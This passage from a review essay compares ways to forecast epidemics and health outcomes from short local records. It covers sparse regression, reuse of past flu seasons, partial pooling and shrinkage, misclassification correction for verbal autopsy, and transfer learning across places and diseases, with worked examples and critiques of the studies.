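The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer nonzero. SPADE4 is small in the sense that it keeps few features, though it selects them from a very large pool. To forecast, it adds the predicted change to today's count, treats the result as tomorrow's count, and repeats this for seven days.

Saha and colleagues first tested SPADE4 on a simulated 180-day epidemic. Without noise, the compartmental model that had generated the data gave the best forecasts, and SPADE4 came close. With noise equal to 5 percent of the peak, SPADE4 did better than both compartmental models before the peak and about as well as SEIR after it. Around the peak, the compartmental models first predicted too many cases and then too few.

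The next tests used Canada's second COVID-19 wave and its fifth, the short, steep Omicron wave, with between 27 and 144 days of training data. SPADE4 quickly followed the turn at the peak, while the SEIR forecasts ended up far above the true curve. SPADE4 also beat an SEIR model whose transmission rate could change over time, by the widest margin in the fifth wave. In further tests on Ebola, Zika and H7N9 flu, SPADE4 had the lowest error in five of six comparisons. The exception was H7N9 with about 40 days of data, where its error was 18 percent, compared with 5 percent for the SEIR model with changing transmission.

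These tests were easier than a health department's task. The Canadian series was national, with high counts, and Saha and colleagues scored forecasts against seven-day averages, in which neighbouring values share six of their seven days. The other three series were cumulative totals, which change little in a week once an outbreak is large. SPADE4 beat some compartmental models, but it was not compared with a persistence baseline, which repeats the last value. The University of Waterloo's *Acting fast when an epidemic hits* credits the method with predicting epidemics "with 95 per cent confidence", but Saha and colleagues checked its 95% intervals on only three one-week forecasts. They warn that the method may fail on very noisy data, and they left seasonal epidemics for later work.

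### Reusing the shapes of past seasons

Forecasters of a seasonal disease can use data from earlier seasons instead of a theory of transmission. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2015) assumed in *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* that the current flu season will look like a past one, after some shifting and stretching. "Empirical Bayes" means that the prior comes from data, here from the same region's earlier seasons.

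They smoothed each past season into a curve *f* and then generated many possible curves for the new season. For each one, they drew a past shape at random, along with a peak height θ, a peak week μ and a pace ν between 0.75 and 1.25. If *b* is the level at which CDC considers flu season to have started and *w* is the week in which the old curve peaked, the new curve in week *t* is

*b* + (θ − *b*)/(max *f* − *b*) × [*f*((*t* − μ)/ν + *w*) − *b*]

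For an old season that peaked at 5 percent of doctor visits, with *b* at 2 percent and a new peak of 3.5 percent, the formula halves the curve's height above 2 percent. With ν = 1.25, a rise that took eight weeks takes ten. The method weights each candidate curve by how closely it matches the season so far, then combines the weighted curves into probabilities for the remaining weeks.

Brooks and colleagues tested this on 15 seasons, forecasting each from the others. In most weeks, the method's average error for the season's start, peak week, peak height and length was similar to or lower than that of the best simpler method. They used fully revised data, which no forecaster has in real time. The method also tends to "latch" onto a single past season. In 2013–14, after a sudden peak around New Year, it gave most of the weight to versions of the 2006–07 season, which had a second peak, and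 the forecasts kept predicting another peak that never came.

Latching became rarer with more past seasons, and accuracy was still improving at 15 seasons. A department with two winters of admissions data has only two shapes to reuse, and it has none for a new disease. The department could take shapes from the longer record of doctor visits, but then it would no longer be relying on its own small data set.

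### Ten years of FluSight

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of model types. In the six seasons up to 2019–20, when teams forecast doctor visits for flu-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine learning models. From 2021–22 to 2024–25, when the target was hospital admissions, no type had a consistent advantage.

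This is only partial support for small local models, because statistical models can also be large or draw on many regions. Statistical models led in forecasting doctor visits, for which data go back to 1997, but lost their lead on a new series with little history. Machine learning models did not take the lead on that series either, so a department that preferred a simpler model gave up no consistent advantage. Four seasons are too few to be conclusive, and the review does not cover 2025–26. Part of the difference between model types may also come from experience, because teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast better.

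### When small models fail

Simple mechanistic models can also go badly wrong on short histories. Weitz and Dushoff recount that in September 2014 one group projected that Ebola could cause more than a million new cases by mid-January if nobody intervened. The whole epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. A large international response followed the projection, so modelling error doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap does show how far a forecast can drift when the transmission rate stays fixed while people change their behaviour. *Adaptive Bayesian Learning and Forecasting of Epidemic Evolution* calls models with constant rates inappropriate once governments impose and lift restrictions. For dengue, a seasonal disease, Shukla and colleagues found that a climate-driven compartmental model failed when it had only 78 weeks of data.

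Adding detail to a model is a poor way to make up for scarce data. *Predictability* (2020) notes that a continuum of parameter sets often fits the same epidemic curve, and that an SIR model reproduced the Wuhan outbreak better than an SEIR model did. *Predicting subnational incidence of COVID-19 cases and deaths in EU countries* warns that its detailed regional model may have too many parameters for the early stages of an outbreak.

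Defenders of small models can answer that stronger priors limit the damage. A prior on the infectious period would have prevented the six-hour estimate for New York, and a prior on how quickly transmission can change lets a forecaster relax the assumption of a constant rate while still constraining the curve. But the forecast then depends heavily on the prior. If the prior is wrong, a few weeks of data will not correct it, and the intervals may also be too narrow.

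Combining several models protects against a single bad one. If five models forecast 90, 100, 110, 120 and 900 admissions, their median is 110, and the forecast of 900 barely affects it. Hines and colleagues found that the FluSight ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year. In his thesis, Brooks reports that a weighted combination of flu models on average matched or beat its best member. But combining models cannot remove an error they all share, such as the assumption that people will keep behaving as they do now.

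*Dynamic models augmented by hierarchical data* describes an HIV model that combines transmission equations with prior knowledge. Analysts fitted it to each area of a country separately, but even with the prior knowledge, many areas had too little data for stable results. The paper therefore adds information from the other areas.

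## The case for partial pooling across places

Partial pooling, or shrinkage, lies between fitting every place separately and assuming all places are the same. Statisticians treat the true values for all places as draws from one distribution, estimate that distribution from all the data, and use it to decide how far to pull each local estimate toward the group average.

### How much to trust local data

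Suppose a place has *n* independent observations with variance *s*², so that its local mean has an error variance of *s*²/*n*. The true values of different places vary around the group mean with variance *t*². An estimate that gives weight *w* to the local mean and 1 − *w* to the group mean has an expected squared error of

*w*² × *s*²/*n* + (1 − *w*)² × *t*²

The *s*² term comes from chance in the local data, and the *t*² term from real differences between the place and the group. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

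*w* = *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²/*n*)

In this example, the variance of observations within a place is *s*² = 9, the variance of true means between places is *t*² = 1, the local mean is 10 and the group mean is 6. With two observations, the local mean has an error variance of 4.5, so its weight *w* is 0.18 and the partially pooled estimate is 6.73. With twenty observations, *w* is 0.69 and the estimate is 8.76. The local and group means get equal weight at *s*²/*t*² observations, which is nine here. Across many places with two observations each, the partially pooled estimates have a mean squared error of 0.82, compared with 4.5 for the local means and 1 for the group mean.

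In practice the forecaster also has to estimate *t*². The local means have variance *t*² + *s*²/*n*, so subtracting *s*²/*n* from their observed variance gives an estimate of *t*². With 50 places and 20 observations in each, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.3. The standard error rises to about 1.2, which is larger than *t*² itself, with either four places and 20 observations in each or 50 places and two observations in each. Bayesian hierarchical models account for this uncertainty by putting a prior on *t*² and averaging over its plausible values. When there are few places, the result depends heavily on that prior.

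### The James–Stein result

In 1956 Charles Stein proved something that *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018) calls "astonishing". Suppose a statistician measures *k* unrelated quantities, each with independent normal error of variance 1. If *k* is at least three, some estimator has a lower total expected squared error than the measurements themselves, whatever the true values are. The version that Willard James and Stein published in 1961 moves each measurement *x* toward a target *m* chosen in advance:

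estimate = *m* + [1 − (*k* − 2)/*S*] × (*x* − *m*)

Here *S* is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the target, and the bracket is in effect an estimate of *w*. If the measurements lie far from the target, *S* is large and the estimator hardly moves them. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) explains that the guarantee therefore holds however far the truth is from the target, whereas an estimator with a fixed weight has no such guarantee. The improvement gets smaller as that distance grows, so a well-chosen target still matters.

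The guarantee applies to the total error across places, not to the error for each place. If nine of ten places are exactly at the target and one is five standard errors above it, the James–Stein estimator lowers the total expected squared error from 10 to about 8. The error for each of the nine ordinary places falls from 1 to about 0.6, but the error for the unusual place rises from 1 to about 2.7. A state dividing a budget among ten counties might accept that trade, but the unusual county would expect a more accurate estimate from its own data alone.

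*Why the Decision Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (2012) objects that independence leaves no statistical reason to connect the separate means. The objection is weaker for health data, because neighbouring counties share diseases, seasons and reporting rules. Their true rates are therefore similar, which makes the gains from pooling large.

### From averages to forecasts

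A hierarchical time-series model applies the same idea to each part of a forecast. It might give every county its own average level, trend and seasonal pattern, each drawn from a distribution across counties. (Pooled machine-learning models also share information between places, but without specifying these distributions.) Pooling matters most for the trend, because errors in the trend compound over the forecast period. Suppose a small county's deaths seem to be growing by 5 percent a month, with a standard error of 2 points, while the state average is 1 percent and true county trends vary around it with a standard deviation of about half a point. The model then gives the local trend a weight of only 0.06. Over a year, the raw trend predicts an 80 percent increase in deaths, while the pooled trend predicts 16 percent.

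Spatial smoothing borrows information mainly from neighbouring places. In a conditional autoregressive model, the expected effect for a county is the average of its neighbours' effects, and counties with more neighbours get a tighter prior. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, a study of overdose deaths, uses the Besag–York–Mollié model, a common extension that adds an independent effect for each county so that it can differ from those around it. The study also gives each county its own trend and each state its own level, which allows for a jump at a state border.

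Small-area estimation deals with places where a survey or register has too few people for a direct estimate. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Multi‐State Data Integration Approach for Estimating County‐Level Prevalence*, estimated opioid misuse for every US county, although only some states have county-level prevalence data. Their model links the county estimates to state-level figures and to counts of overdose deaths. Agencies often suppress small counts to protect privacy. In their preprint, Feng and colleagues treat a suppressed count as any number up to the cutoff, which keeps the information that deaths were few. *A Bayesian Spatio-Temporal Top-Down Framework for Estimating Opioid Use Disorder Risk* (2025) first estimates each state's total number of people with the disorder and then divides it among the counties, so that the county figures agree with the state's.

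### Overdose deaths in Georgia and Ohio

*The Hidden Toll of COVID-19 on Opioid Mortality in Georgia* (2025) uses partial pooling to forecast opioid deaths in each Georgia county. Each county has only 24 values, its monthly opioid deaths for 2018 and 2019. A Bayesian model with spatial and temporal terms forecasts each county's monthly risk through 2022 as if the pandemic had not happened. Subtracting the forecast from the actual deaths gives the excess deaths.

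A simpler model for counts shows what such pooling does to a small county. Suppose county death rates average 20 per 100,000 people a year, with a standard deviation of 8 between counties. If the rates follow a gamma distribution and the deaths a Poisson distribution, the group is worth as much as 6.25 deaths among 31,250 people observed for a year. The forecaster adds these figures to each county's own:

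| County | Deaths in two years | Raw rate per 100,000 | Pooled rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 people | 0 | 0 | 10.2 |
| 15,000 people | 12 | 40 | 29.8 |
| 300,000 people | 240 | 40 | 39.0 |

The two counties with a raw rate of 40 get different forecasts because the larger one has twenty times as much evidence. The county with no deaths gets a forecast above zero, which is more realistic than predicting that it will never have any.

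However, pooling across counties cannot make up for only two years of data. The Georgia model extends the trends of 2018 and 2019 for three more years, and the drug supply can change in that time. *Spatiotemporal forecasting of opioid-related fatal overdoses* describes four waves of the US epidemic, driven in turn by prescription opioids, heroin, fentanyl, and fentanyl combined with stimulants. If the supply changed in every Georgia county at once, the model would count the resulting deaths as pandemic excess, and data from more counties would not reveal the mistake.

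Small areas are a problem here too. *Area-specific autoencoder spatiotemporal graph neural networks for opioid overdose death prediction* reports that a preliminary attempt to predict overdose deaths in Ohio by postcode area had a symmetric percentage error of 162.55 percent. This measure divides each forecast's error by the average of the forecast and the outcome, so it reaches its maximum of 200 percent whenever nobody dies and the forecast is above zero, even if the forecast was 0.1 deaths. The figure therefore partly reflects how many areas had no deaths. Absolute error or the weighted interval score would be a fairer test for a pooled model, whose forecasts are almost never exactly zero.

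### Correcting a cause-of-death classifier

*Regularized Bayesian transfer learning for population-level etiological distributions* (Datta, Fiksel and colleagues, 2020) estimates the share of a country's deaths due to each cause. It shrinks these estimates toward the output of a model trained elsewhere instead of toward a group average. The estimates describe the present rather than the future, but producing them poses the same problem of combining a large model with very few local data.

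Most deaths in low- and middle-income countries happen without an autopsy. Instead, interviewers ask relatives 200 to 350 questions about the person's symptoms, and a computer classifier uses the answers to assign a cause. This procedure is called verbal autopsy. Training a classifier requires deaths whose true cause doctors have established. One public database has more than 10,000 such deaths from four countries, but the country of interest may have only 20 to 100. When Datta and colleagues applied classifiers trained on the child deaths from outside Tanzania to Tanzanian children, some error rates were as high as 60 percent.

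They left the classifier alone and used the local deaths only to measure its mistakes. Let *p*ᵢ be the true share of deaths from cause *i*, *q*ⱼ the share that the classifier assigns to cause *j*, and *m*ᵢⱼ the probability that it assigns cause *j* to a death that was really from cause *i*. Then

*q*ⱼ = sum over *i* of *m*ᵢⱼ × *p*ᵢ

The table of all *m*ᵢⱼ is the misclassification matrix. With five causes it has 20 unknown rates, whereas retraining a classifier on 250 questions would require estimating more than a thousand. The classifier's shares *q* are precise because they come from thousands of interviews. Once the matrix is known, solving the equations gives *p*.

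Suppose pneumonia and diarrhoea are the only causes of death. The classifier labels every pneumonia death correctly but labels 65 percent of diarrhoea deaths as pneumonia, and it labels 21 percent of all deaths as diarrhoea. Since it labels only 35 percent of diarrhoea deaths correctly, the true share is 0.21/0.35, or 60 percent. But if the 35 percent was estimated from only 20 local diarrhoea deaths, its standard error is about 11 points. An estimate of 25 percent would have given a share of 84 percent, and an estimate of 20 percent would have given an impossible 105 percent.

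Datta and colleagues stabilise the matrix by shrinking each row toward a perfect classifier, which assigns every death to its true cause. For a cause with *n*ᵢ local labelled deaths,

shrunk row = (1 − λᵢ) × observed row + λᵢ × perfect row, where λᵢ = γᵢ/(*n*ᵢ + γᵢ)

The weight on local data is *n*ᵢ/(*n*ᵢ + γᵢ), which has the same form as *w*, with γᵢ in place of *s*²/*t*². If γ is 5 in the example, the 20 deaths get a weight of 0.8, and the detection rate becomes 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 100 = 48 percent. The corrected share is then 44 percent, a little more than halfway from 21 to 60 percent. The full method does this with a Dirichlet prior and estimates γ along with the other parameters.

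If there are no local labelled deaths, λ is 1 and the method returns the classifier's original shares. Datta and colleagues prove that, in the limit of their prior, this also happens for any sample size when the classifier makes no mistakes on the local deaths. An agency can therefore start using the method before it has any local labels and let the correction grow as labels arrive.

They tested the method on simulations built from 2,064 child deaths. When the classifier had large, systematic errors, the correction raised the accuracy score by as much as 0.3, on a scale where 1 means all the shares are right. *Regularized Bayesian transfer learning for population level etiological distributions* (2018), a preprint with more detailed results, shows one case in which the correction did slightly worse than the original classifier. In that case, the classifier made only small errors, there were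 few local labels, and the labelled deaths had a very different mix of causes from the population. Without shrinkage, the typical result was similar but extreme errors were much more common, especially with few labels.

In the preprint, the correction outperformed both a classifier trained only on local deaths and one trained on local and outside deaths together. Simply adding the local deaths to the training data changed little, because the outside deaths far outnumbered them.

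In tests on real deaths from India and Tanzania, with 50 to 200 local labels, the corrected shares were at least as accurate as the original ones. The gain was small in India and larger in Tanzania, where it grew with the number of labels. But Datta and colleagues drew the labelled deaths from the same records they used for the test, so the error rates in the two sets were almost certain to match, which a health agency cannot assume about its own data.

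### Pooling the error rates across countries

Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues (2023) later applied partial pooling to the matrices themselves in *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices*. They had data on 570 newborn deaths from six countries, an average of fewer than four for each entry of the country matrices. They centred each country's error rates on the pooled rates and estimated from the data how strongly to pull them towards those rates. For the share of deaths that the classifier gets right, the pooled rate carried about as much weight as data on 24 deaths. The estimate for a country with 24 deaths from a given cause therefore depends about equally on that country's data and on the pooled rate.

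When the researchers left out one country at a time and predicted its error rates, the partially pooled model and a fully pooled one gave similar point predictions. The partially pooled model had better interval scores for 55 percent of the cause pairs, because its wider intervals allowed for differences between countries. For a country with no labels, the main benefit of partial pooling is therefore a more realistic estimate of uncertainty.

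Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms*, repeated the analysis with 1,379 newborn deaths and 1,080 deaths of older children from seven countries. The country-specific model's estimates were 34 to 38 percent closer to the observed error rates than those from full pooling for newborns, and 13 to 24 percent closer for older children. They made this comparison on the same deaths they used to fit the model, and a more flexible model almost always looks better on the data used to fit it.

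They then corrected the estimated causes of 1,192 newborn deaths from a national survey in Mozambique. When they combined three classifiers, the correction raised the share due to sepsis, meningitis and other infections from 26 to 58 percent (95% interval 47 to 68 percent) and lowered the share due to premature birth from 29 to 12 percent. These figures might change a health ministry's priorities, but nobody can check them directly because the true causes of the surveyed deaths are unknown.

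### When the correction fails

The method assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on the labelled deaths as in the wider population. Nobody can test this without labels from that population, and there are reasons to doubt it. One classifier recognised 31 percent of newborn infection deaths in Kenya but only 6 percent in South Africa. Some errors come from the interviews. The classifier needs a record of how soon the baby cried to identify deaths from lack of oxygen at birth, but this was missing for 11 of 17 such deaths in South Africa. If survey interviewers ask about this more carefully than interviewers at the study sites did, the measured error rates no longer apply. The rates can also change over time.

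The correction also becomes unreliable when the classifier can barely distinguish two causes. If it labels 35 percent of diarrhoea deaths and 30 percent of all other deaths as diarrhoea, an error of one percentage point in the reported share changes the corrected share by 20 points. *VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes software that by default leaves a cause uncorrected if the classifier's rate of assigning it varies by less than 10 points across the true causes.

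Long lists of causes are also difficult to handle, because the number of error rates rises from 20 for five causes to 380 for twenty. *Bayesian Nested Latent Class Models for Cause-of-Death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies* (2021) calls estimation for longer lists with limited local labels an open problem. Many children also die of several conditions at once, and a method that allows only one cause per death cannot represent this.

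### Does pooling hide real outliers?

Partial pooling treats an extreme local value mostly as noise, so it can miss a place that really is extreme. In the first example, a place whose true value is 10 would on average get an estimate of 6.73 from two observations. This is partly because the model assumes that true values follow a normal distribution. With a group mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, that assumption implies that only about one place in 30,000 has a true value above 10.

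A heavy-tailed prior, such as a Student *t* distribution, assigns more probability to extreme places. With three degrees of freedom and the same variance as the original prior, it raises the estimate based on twenty observations from 8.76 to about 9.5. With only two observations, the estimate is about 6.6, slightly lower than with the original prior. A heavy-tailed prior therefore reduces the shrinkage of a real outlier only when there is enough local evidence to distinguish it from noise.

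Grouping similar places can help even with very little local data. If the place belongs to a group of former mining counties that average 9, and the variances stay the same, two observations give an estimate of 9.18. Forecasters can group places by income, age or climate, or shrink each place's estimate toward a prediction from these variables. *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators* (2016) develops estimators that find the groups from the measurements themselves. But smaller groups give less reliable estimates of the mean and *t*², and a forecaster who forms groups after seeing the outliers may be fitting noise.

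Pooled estimates are also poor for finding hot spots. With two observations per place, the estimates in the example have a standard deviation of 0.43, while the true values have a standard deviation of 1, so a map of the estimates would make the counties look much more similar than they are. A health department can instead map the probability that each county exceeds a level that matters. In the original example with the normal prior, the place with an estimate of 6.73 has an 8 percent chance of a true value above 8, compared with 2 percent for a place with no observations. With twenty observations instead of two, the first place's chance is 91 percent.

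## The case for training on related places, reporting systems and diseases

Partial pooling shares estimates, such as an average or a trend, across places. A forecaster can also pool training examples. Each example is a few weeks of rising or falling counts and what happened next, and it can come from the target series, another state, an older reporting system or another disease. A model trained on all these examples can forecast a series that has very few of its own.

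### Turning short series into a large training set

The forecaster first cuts every series into short overlapping windows, each nine weeks long, for example, and pairs each window with the count one, two, three or four weeks later. Each pair becomes one row of the training set. The forecaster rescales the rows so that large and small places are comparable, then fits a single model to all of them. To forecast, they rescale the latest nine weeks of the target series in the same way, apply the model, and convert the result back into admissions.

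A record of 104 weeks contains 92 windows for which all four later counts are known, so two seasons in one state give 368 rows. Adding other states and an older data stream soon produces many more:

| Training data | Windows | Rows | Different winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, two seasons of admissions | 92 | 368 | 2 |
| Fifty states, the same two seasons | 4,600 | 18,400 | 2 |
| The same, plus ten earlier seasons of doctor visits in each state | 30,000 | 120,000 | 12 |

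These rows are far from independent, because the four rows from one window have identical inputs and neighbouring windows share eight of their nine weeks. Only the older data stream adds new winters.

Because of the overlap, a fair test holds back whole seasons. If the forecaster instead sets aside a random fifth of the rows, almost every test row has a near copy in the training set, and a model that has merely memorised the data will score well.

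Pooled training works if series that have looked alike in recent weeks, after rescaling, also tend to develop alike in the following weeks. This is more plausible for flu admissions and doctor visits for flu than for flu and a mosquito-borne disease.

### Flusion: several flu records, one model

*Flusion* applies this method to the health department's problem of forecasting flu admissions. At the start of the 2023–24 season, the target data, from CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), included only one season with a normal pattern. *Flusion* added two longer records to the training data. FluSurv-NET gives the rate of laboratory-confirmed flu admissions in the areas served by selected hospitals. ILI+ multiplies the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness by the share of laboratory tests that find flu. If 4 percent of visits are for flu-like illness and a quarter of tests are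 positive, ILI+ is 1 percent. *Flusion* left out two seasons disrupted by the 2009 flu pandemic and two disrupted by COVID-19.

To put the records on a common scale, they converted NHSN admissions to rates per 100,000 people and took the fourth root of every value. They then divided each result by the 95th percentile for its place and source, and subtracted the mean. The fourth root keeps peak weeks from dominating the training. For example, it reduces a twentyfold rise, from 20 to 400 admissions, to about a twofold rise.

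The main component of the system uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier trees. Every row has 114 inputs. Seventy-one identify the data source, the location and whether it is a state, a region or the nation. Another 39 describe the recent level, slope and curvature of the series, and the last four give the population, the week of the season, the distance from Christmas and the forecast horizon. The model predicts the change since the latest reported value, so predicting no change gives the same forecast as the persistence baseline.

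All the inputs that describe recent flu activity come from the row's own place and source. A forecast for Ohio does not use this week's admissions in Michigan. Michigan's data affect the forecast only by adding training examples of how flu develops.

FluSight asks for 23 quantiles of each forecast, and the developers trained a separate model for each quantile. For the 90th percentile, the training penalty is 0.9 for each unit the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high. The average penalty is lowest when outcomes exceed the forecast one time in ten. The developers fitted each model 100 times, each time on a random 70 percent of the seasons, and took the median result. Sampling whole seasons kept the overlapping rows from each winter together.

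They averaged this model with two others, a boosted model without the inputs on recent level and a Bayesian autoregressive model that predicts each week from the previous eight. They trained the autoregressive model only on NHSN data. One season from one state was too little data to estimate its 24 coefficients, so all places shared them, but each place had its own noise level.

After the season, the developers retrained the main model on less data to find out what had made the difference. They scored state-level forecasts by weighted interval score (WIS):

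| Model | Training data | Average WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Three sources, all places | 30.3 | 94.7% |
| Boosted trees | Three sources, one state at a time | 37.8 | 89.1% |
| Autoregressive | NHSN only, all places | 39.5 | 91.7% |
| Boosted trees | NHSN only, all places | 41.5 | 83.8% |
| Persistence baseline | NHSN only | 48.5 | 88.8% |

Removing the other places raised the WIS by 25 percent, and removing the other sources raised it by 37 percent. The older seasons therefore helped more than the extra states, as one would expect when the data cover few winters. With less data, the boosted model's intervals were also too narrow. When the developers trained it on NHSN data alone, it did worse than the simpler autoregressive model, so it was worth using only with the older seasons from the other sources.

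Other design choices mattered much less. The average of all three models scored 30.2, almost the same as the main model alone, and leaving out the fourth root raised the main model's score only to 31.1. The developers had also tried to make the older records more consistent by scaling up FluSurv-NET rates for missed cases and using ILI+ instead of all flu-like illness, but the score improved slightly, to 29.1, without these corrections. The older records were evidently useful as examples of flu seasons even when they did not measure flu consistently.

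These comparisons cover a single season. They don't include a model trained on one state's NHSN record alone, so they cannot show the full gain over a local forecast. A model trained on past seasons can also miss an unusual turn. In early February 2024, *Flusion* predicted that admissions would keep falling in New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan, but all three states were heading for a second peak.

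### Reconstructing the missing years

In *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*, Meyer, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the older doctor-visit data differently, converting past visits into estimated admissions and adding these to the start of each state's short series. An ordinary forecasting model can then treat the whole series as real data. This system came second in FluSight in 2023–24, behind *Flusion*.

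The conversion relied on nine states with long records of both visits and flu admissions. Meyer and colleagues replaced each week's percentage of visits for flu-like illness with a score based on its rank. The median week scores 0, and a week higher than 84 percent of the others scores about 1. They then fitted one straight line to the data from all nine states:

log(admissions per 100,000 + 1) = 0.483 + 0.593 × visit score

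According to this line, a median week had 0.6 admissions per 100,000 people, and a week with a score of 2, which is higher than about 98 percent of weeks, had 4.3.

They applied the line to every state except Florida, which had no visit data. They dropped everything from July 2019 to June 2021 because the pandemic had distorted the records. To close the gap, they moved the reconstructed years forward by 104 weeks, which kept the seasons aligned, and joined them to the real admissions. This added about ten seasons for most states.

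Meyer and colleagues then compared forecasts with and without the reconstructed years, using an ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own recent values and recent forecast errors. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), which resembles the mean absolute error (MAE) but gives large misses more weight. The table shows each RMSE divided by that of the persistence baseline, so values below 1 beat the baseline:

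| Weeks ahead | 2022–23, with added years | 2022–23, without | 2023–24, with added years | 2023–24, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.44 | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.73 | 0.88 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.78 | 0.86 | 2.40 |

The difference between the two versions overstates the benefit of the added years, because a forecaster with only the short record could have used the persistence baseline instead. With the added years, the model's error was 11 to 22 percent lower than that baseline's. A vector autoregression, which forecasts all states together, gained less. Its error was 0.94 to 1.06 times the baseline's without the added years and 0.87 to 0.98 times with them, though the two versions did not cover exactly the same places.

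The reconstruction is rough. The line explains only 52 percent of the variation in the logged admission rates, and its predictions have a standard deviation about 0.72 times that of the real values, so they tend to be too low in high weeks. When Meyer and colleagues compared reconstructed and real admissions for 2022–23 and 2023–24, the timing matched well, with a correlation of about 0.9. They describe the reconstructed peaks as generally too low, although in one chart caption they describe them as slightly too high. They suspect that the relation between visits and admissions changes when flu is intense.

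The ranking step may also hide differences between states. If it ranked each state's weeks separately, as the formula suggests, it gave every state almost the same range of admission rates, however severe that state's seasons had been.

Such errors can carry over into the forecasts. A model trained on peaks that are too low may predict that a rise will end too early. If the reconstructed series is also smoother than the real one, it is easier to forecast, so intervals based on past errors in forecasting it will be too narrow. Meyer and colleagues had to base their intervals on such errors in 2022–23, but a year later they could use errors from a real season.

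They found no clear relation between how accurately they had reconstructed a state's admissions and how well they forecast that state. They conclude that the general shape and scale of past seasons may matter more than exact values, which fits *Flusion*'s good results with uncorrected data. But comparing states cannot show the effect of an error that all states share, such as peaks that are too low.

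### Borrowing from a similar region

Some researchers have trained a model on one region and applied it to another. Keshavamurthy, Pazdernik and colleagues (2025), in *Meeting Global Health Needs via Infectious Disease Forecasting*, did this for six diseases that people can catch from animals. For each disease, they picked a target region at random and looked for a similar region in the same country with about as many cases in the past six months. They trained one model on the target region's own data and another on the similar region's data, and used both to forecast monthly cases in the target region:

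| Disease | Target region (recent cases) | Similar region (recent cases) | MAE, own data | MAE, similar region's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brucellosis | Jerusalem (34) | Akko (32) | 5.41 | 2.30 |
| Campylobacteriosis | Kalmar, Sweden (122) | Västmanland (124) | 5.01 | 16.98 |
| Q fever | New South Wales (37) | Queensland (48) | 2.85 | 2.00 |
| Tick-borne encephalitis | Saxony-Anhalt (3) | Brandenburg (3) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
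| MERS | Bisha, Saudi Arabia (0) | Eastern Province (0) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Tularemia | Ibaraki, Japan (0) | Saga (0) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The error more than halved in Jerusalem but more than tripled in Kalmar, although Kalmar and Västmanland had almost the same number of recent cases. The last two pairs are not very informative because neither region had any recent cases. Borrowing reduced the error in two of the other four pairs and increased it in the other two.

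Keshavamurthy and colleagues call the results encouraging. They argue that because borrowing did at least as well in more than half of the pairs, more data with the same trend would never show it to be significantly worse. But here they count the tie at zero as a success and ignore the size of the errors. The average error over the six pairs rose from 2.25 to 3.59, almost entirely because of Kalmar. They also chose their best type of model using the test data. Finally, they replaced the target region's data with one other region's instead of combining the two, so the study tested how similar the regions were more than how much extra data can help.

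A study of Kyasanur forest disease is closer to the problem of a short local record. Ticks spread this haemorrhagic fever, which kills 2 to 10 percent of patients. Doctors first identified it in 1957 in the Indian state of Karnataka, and it has recently spread north and south. In *Predicting Kyasanur forest disease in resource-limited settings using event-based surveillance* (2023), Keshavamurthy and Charles forecast monthly cases in the newly affected areas from weather, news reports and internet searches. Case counts were hard to obtain. The official website listed 520 cases from 2010 to 2019, and adding cases from scientific articles raised the total to 1,545.

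The local record for an area in Goa and Maharashtra began in October 2014, two years before the test period. Data from elsewhere came from Karnataka and from a second affected area around Kerala. A neural network trained only on the local record had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 13.6 cases one month ahead. Trained only on the other two areas, it had an MAE of 6.1. When Keshavamurthy and Charles then fine-tuned most of the network on local data, the MAE fell to 4.9. Boosted trees did better than the neural network on local data alone, with an MAE of 7.9, but improved only to 6.7 with the other areas' data.

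The gain was less clear two months ahead. Borrowing lowered the boosted trees' MAE from 7.0 to 5.0 but raised their RMSE from 10.6 to 12.4, so the largest errors got worse. In the Kerala area, borrowing reduced the boosted trees' MAE from 0.7 to 0.2 one month ahead, but the test years had so few cases that any forecast near zero would have done well. The study has no persistence baseline. Keshavamurthy and Charles chose the areas because they were close together and had outbreaks at similar times, and they warn that the results may not apply to other places or diseases.

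### Borrowing from another disease

A new disease has no older records in any region, so forecasters have tried training models on data from diseases that spread in a similar way. Roster, Connaughton and Rodrigues (2022), in *Forecasting new diseases in low-data settings using transfer learning*, used dengue data to forecast Zika and flu data to forecast COVID-19 in Brazilian cities. They cut the series into nine-week windows and forecast two to nine weeks ahead. They trained some models only on the older disease. For others, they also used early data on the new disease, either to retrain a neural network or to give less weight to windows from the older disease that did not resemble the new one.

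For Zika, the reweighting method worked best, but a model trained only on dengue had nearly the same error for forecasts up to five weeks ahead. For COVID-19, the best model was a neural network trained on flu and then fine-tuned on COVID-19. When fine-tuned on the most COVID-19 data, it had lower error than models trained on COVID-19 alone for forecasts up to eight weeks ahead. Those models were trained on half of the cities over the whole period, including the weeks on which they were tested in the other half. Roster and colleagues intended them to measure the lowest achievable error, but the flu-based network's result shows that this measure was too high.

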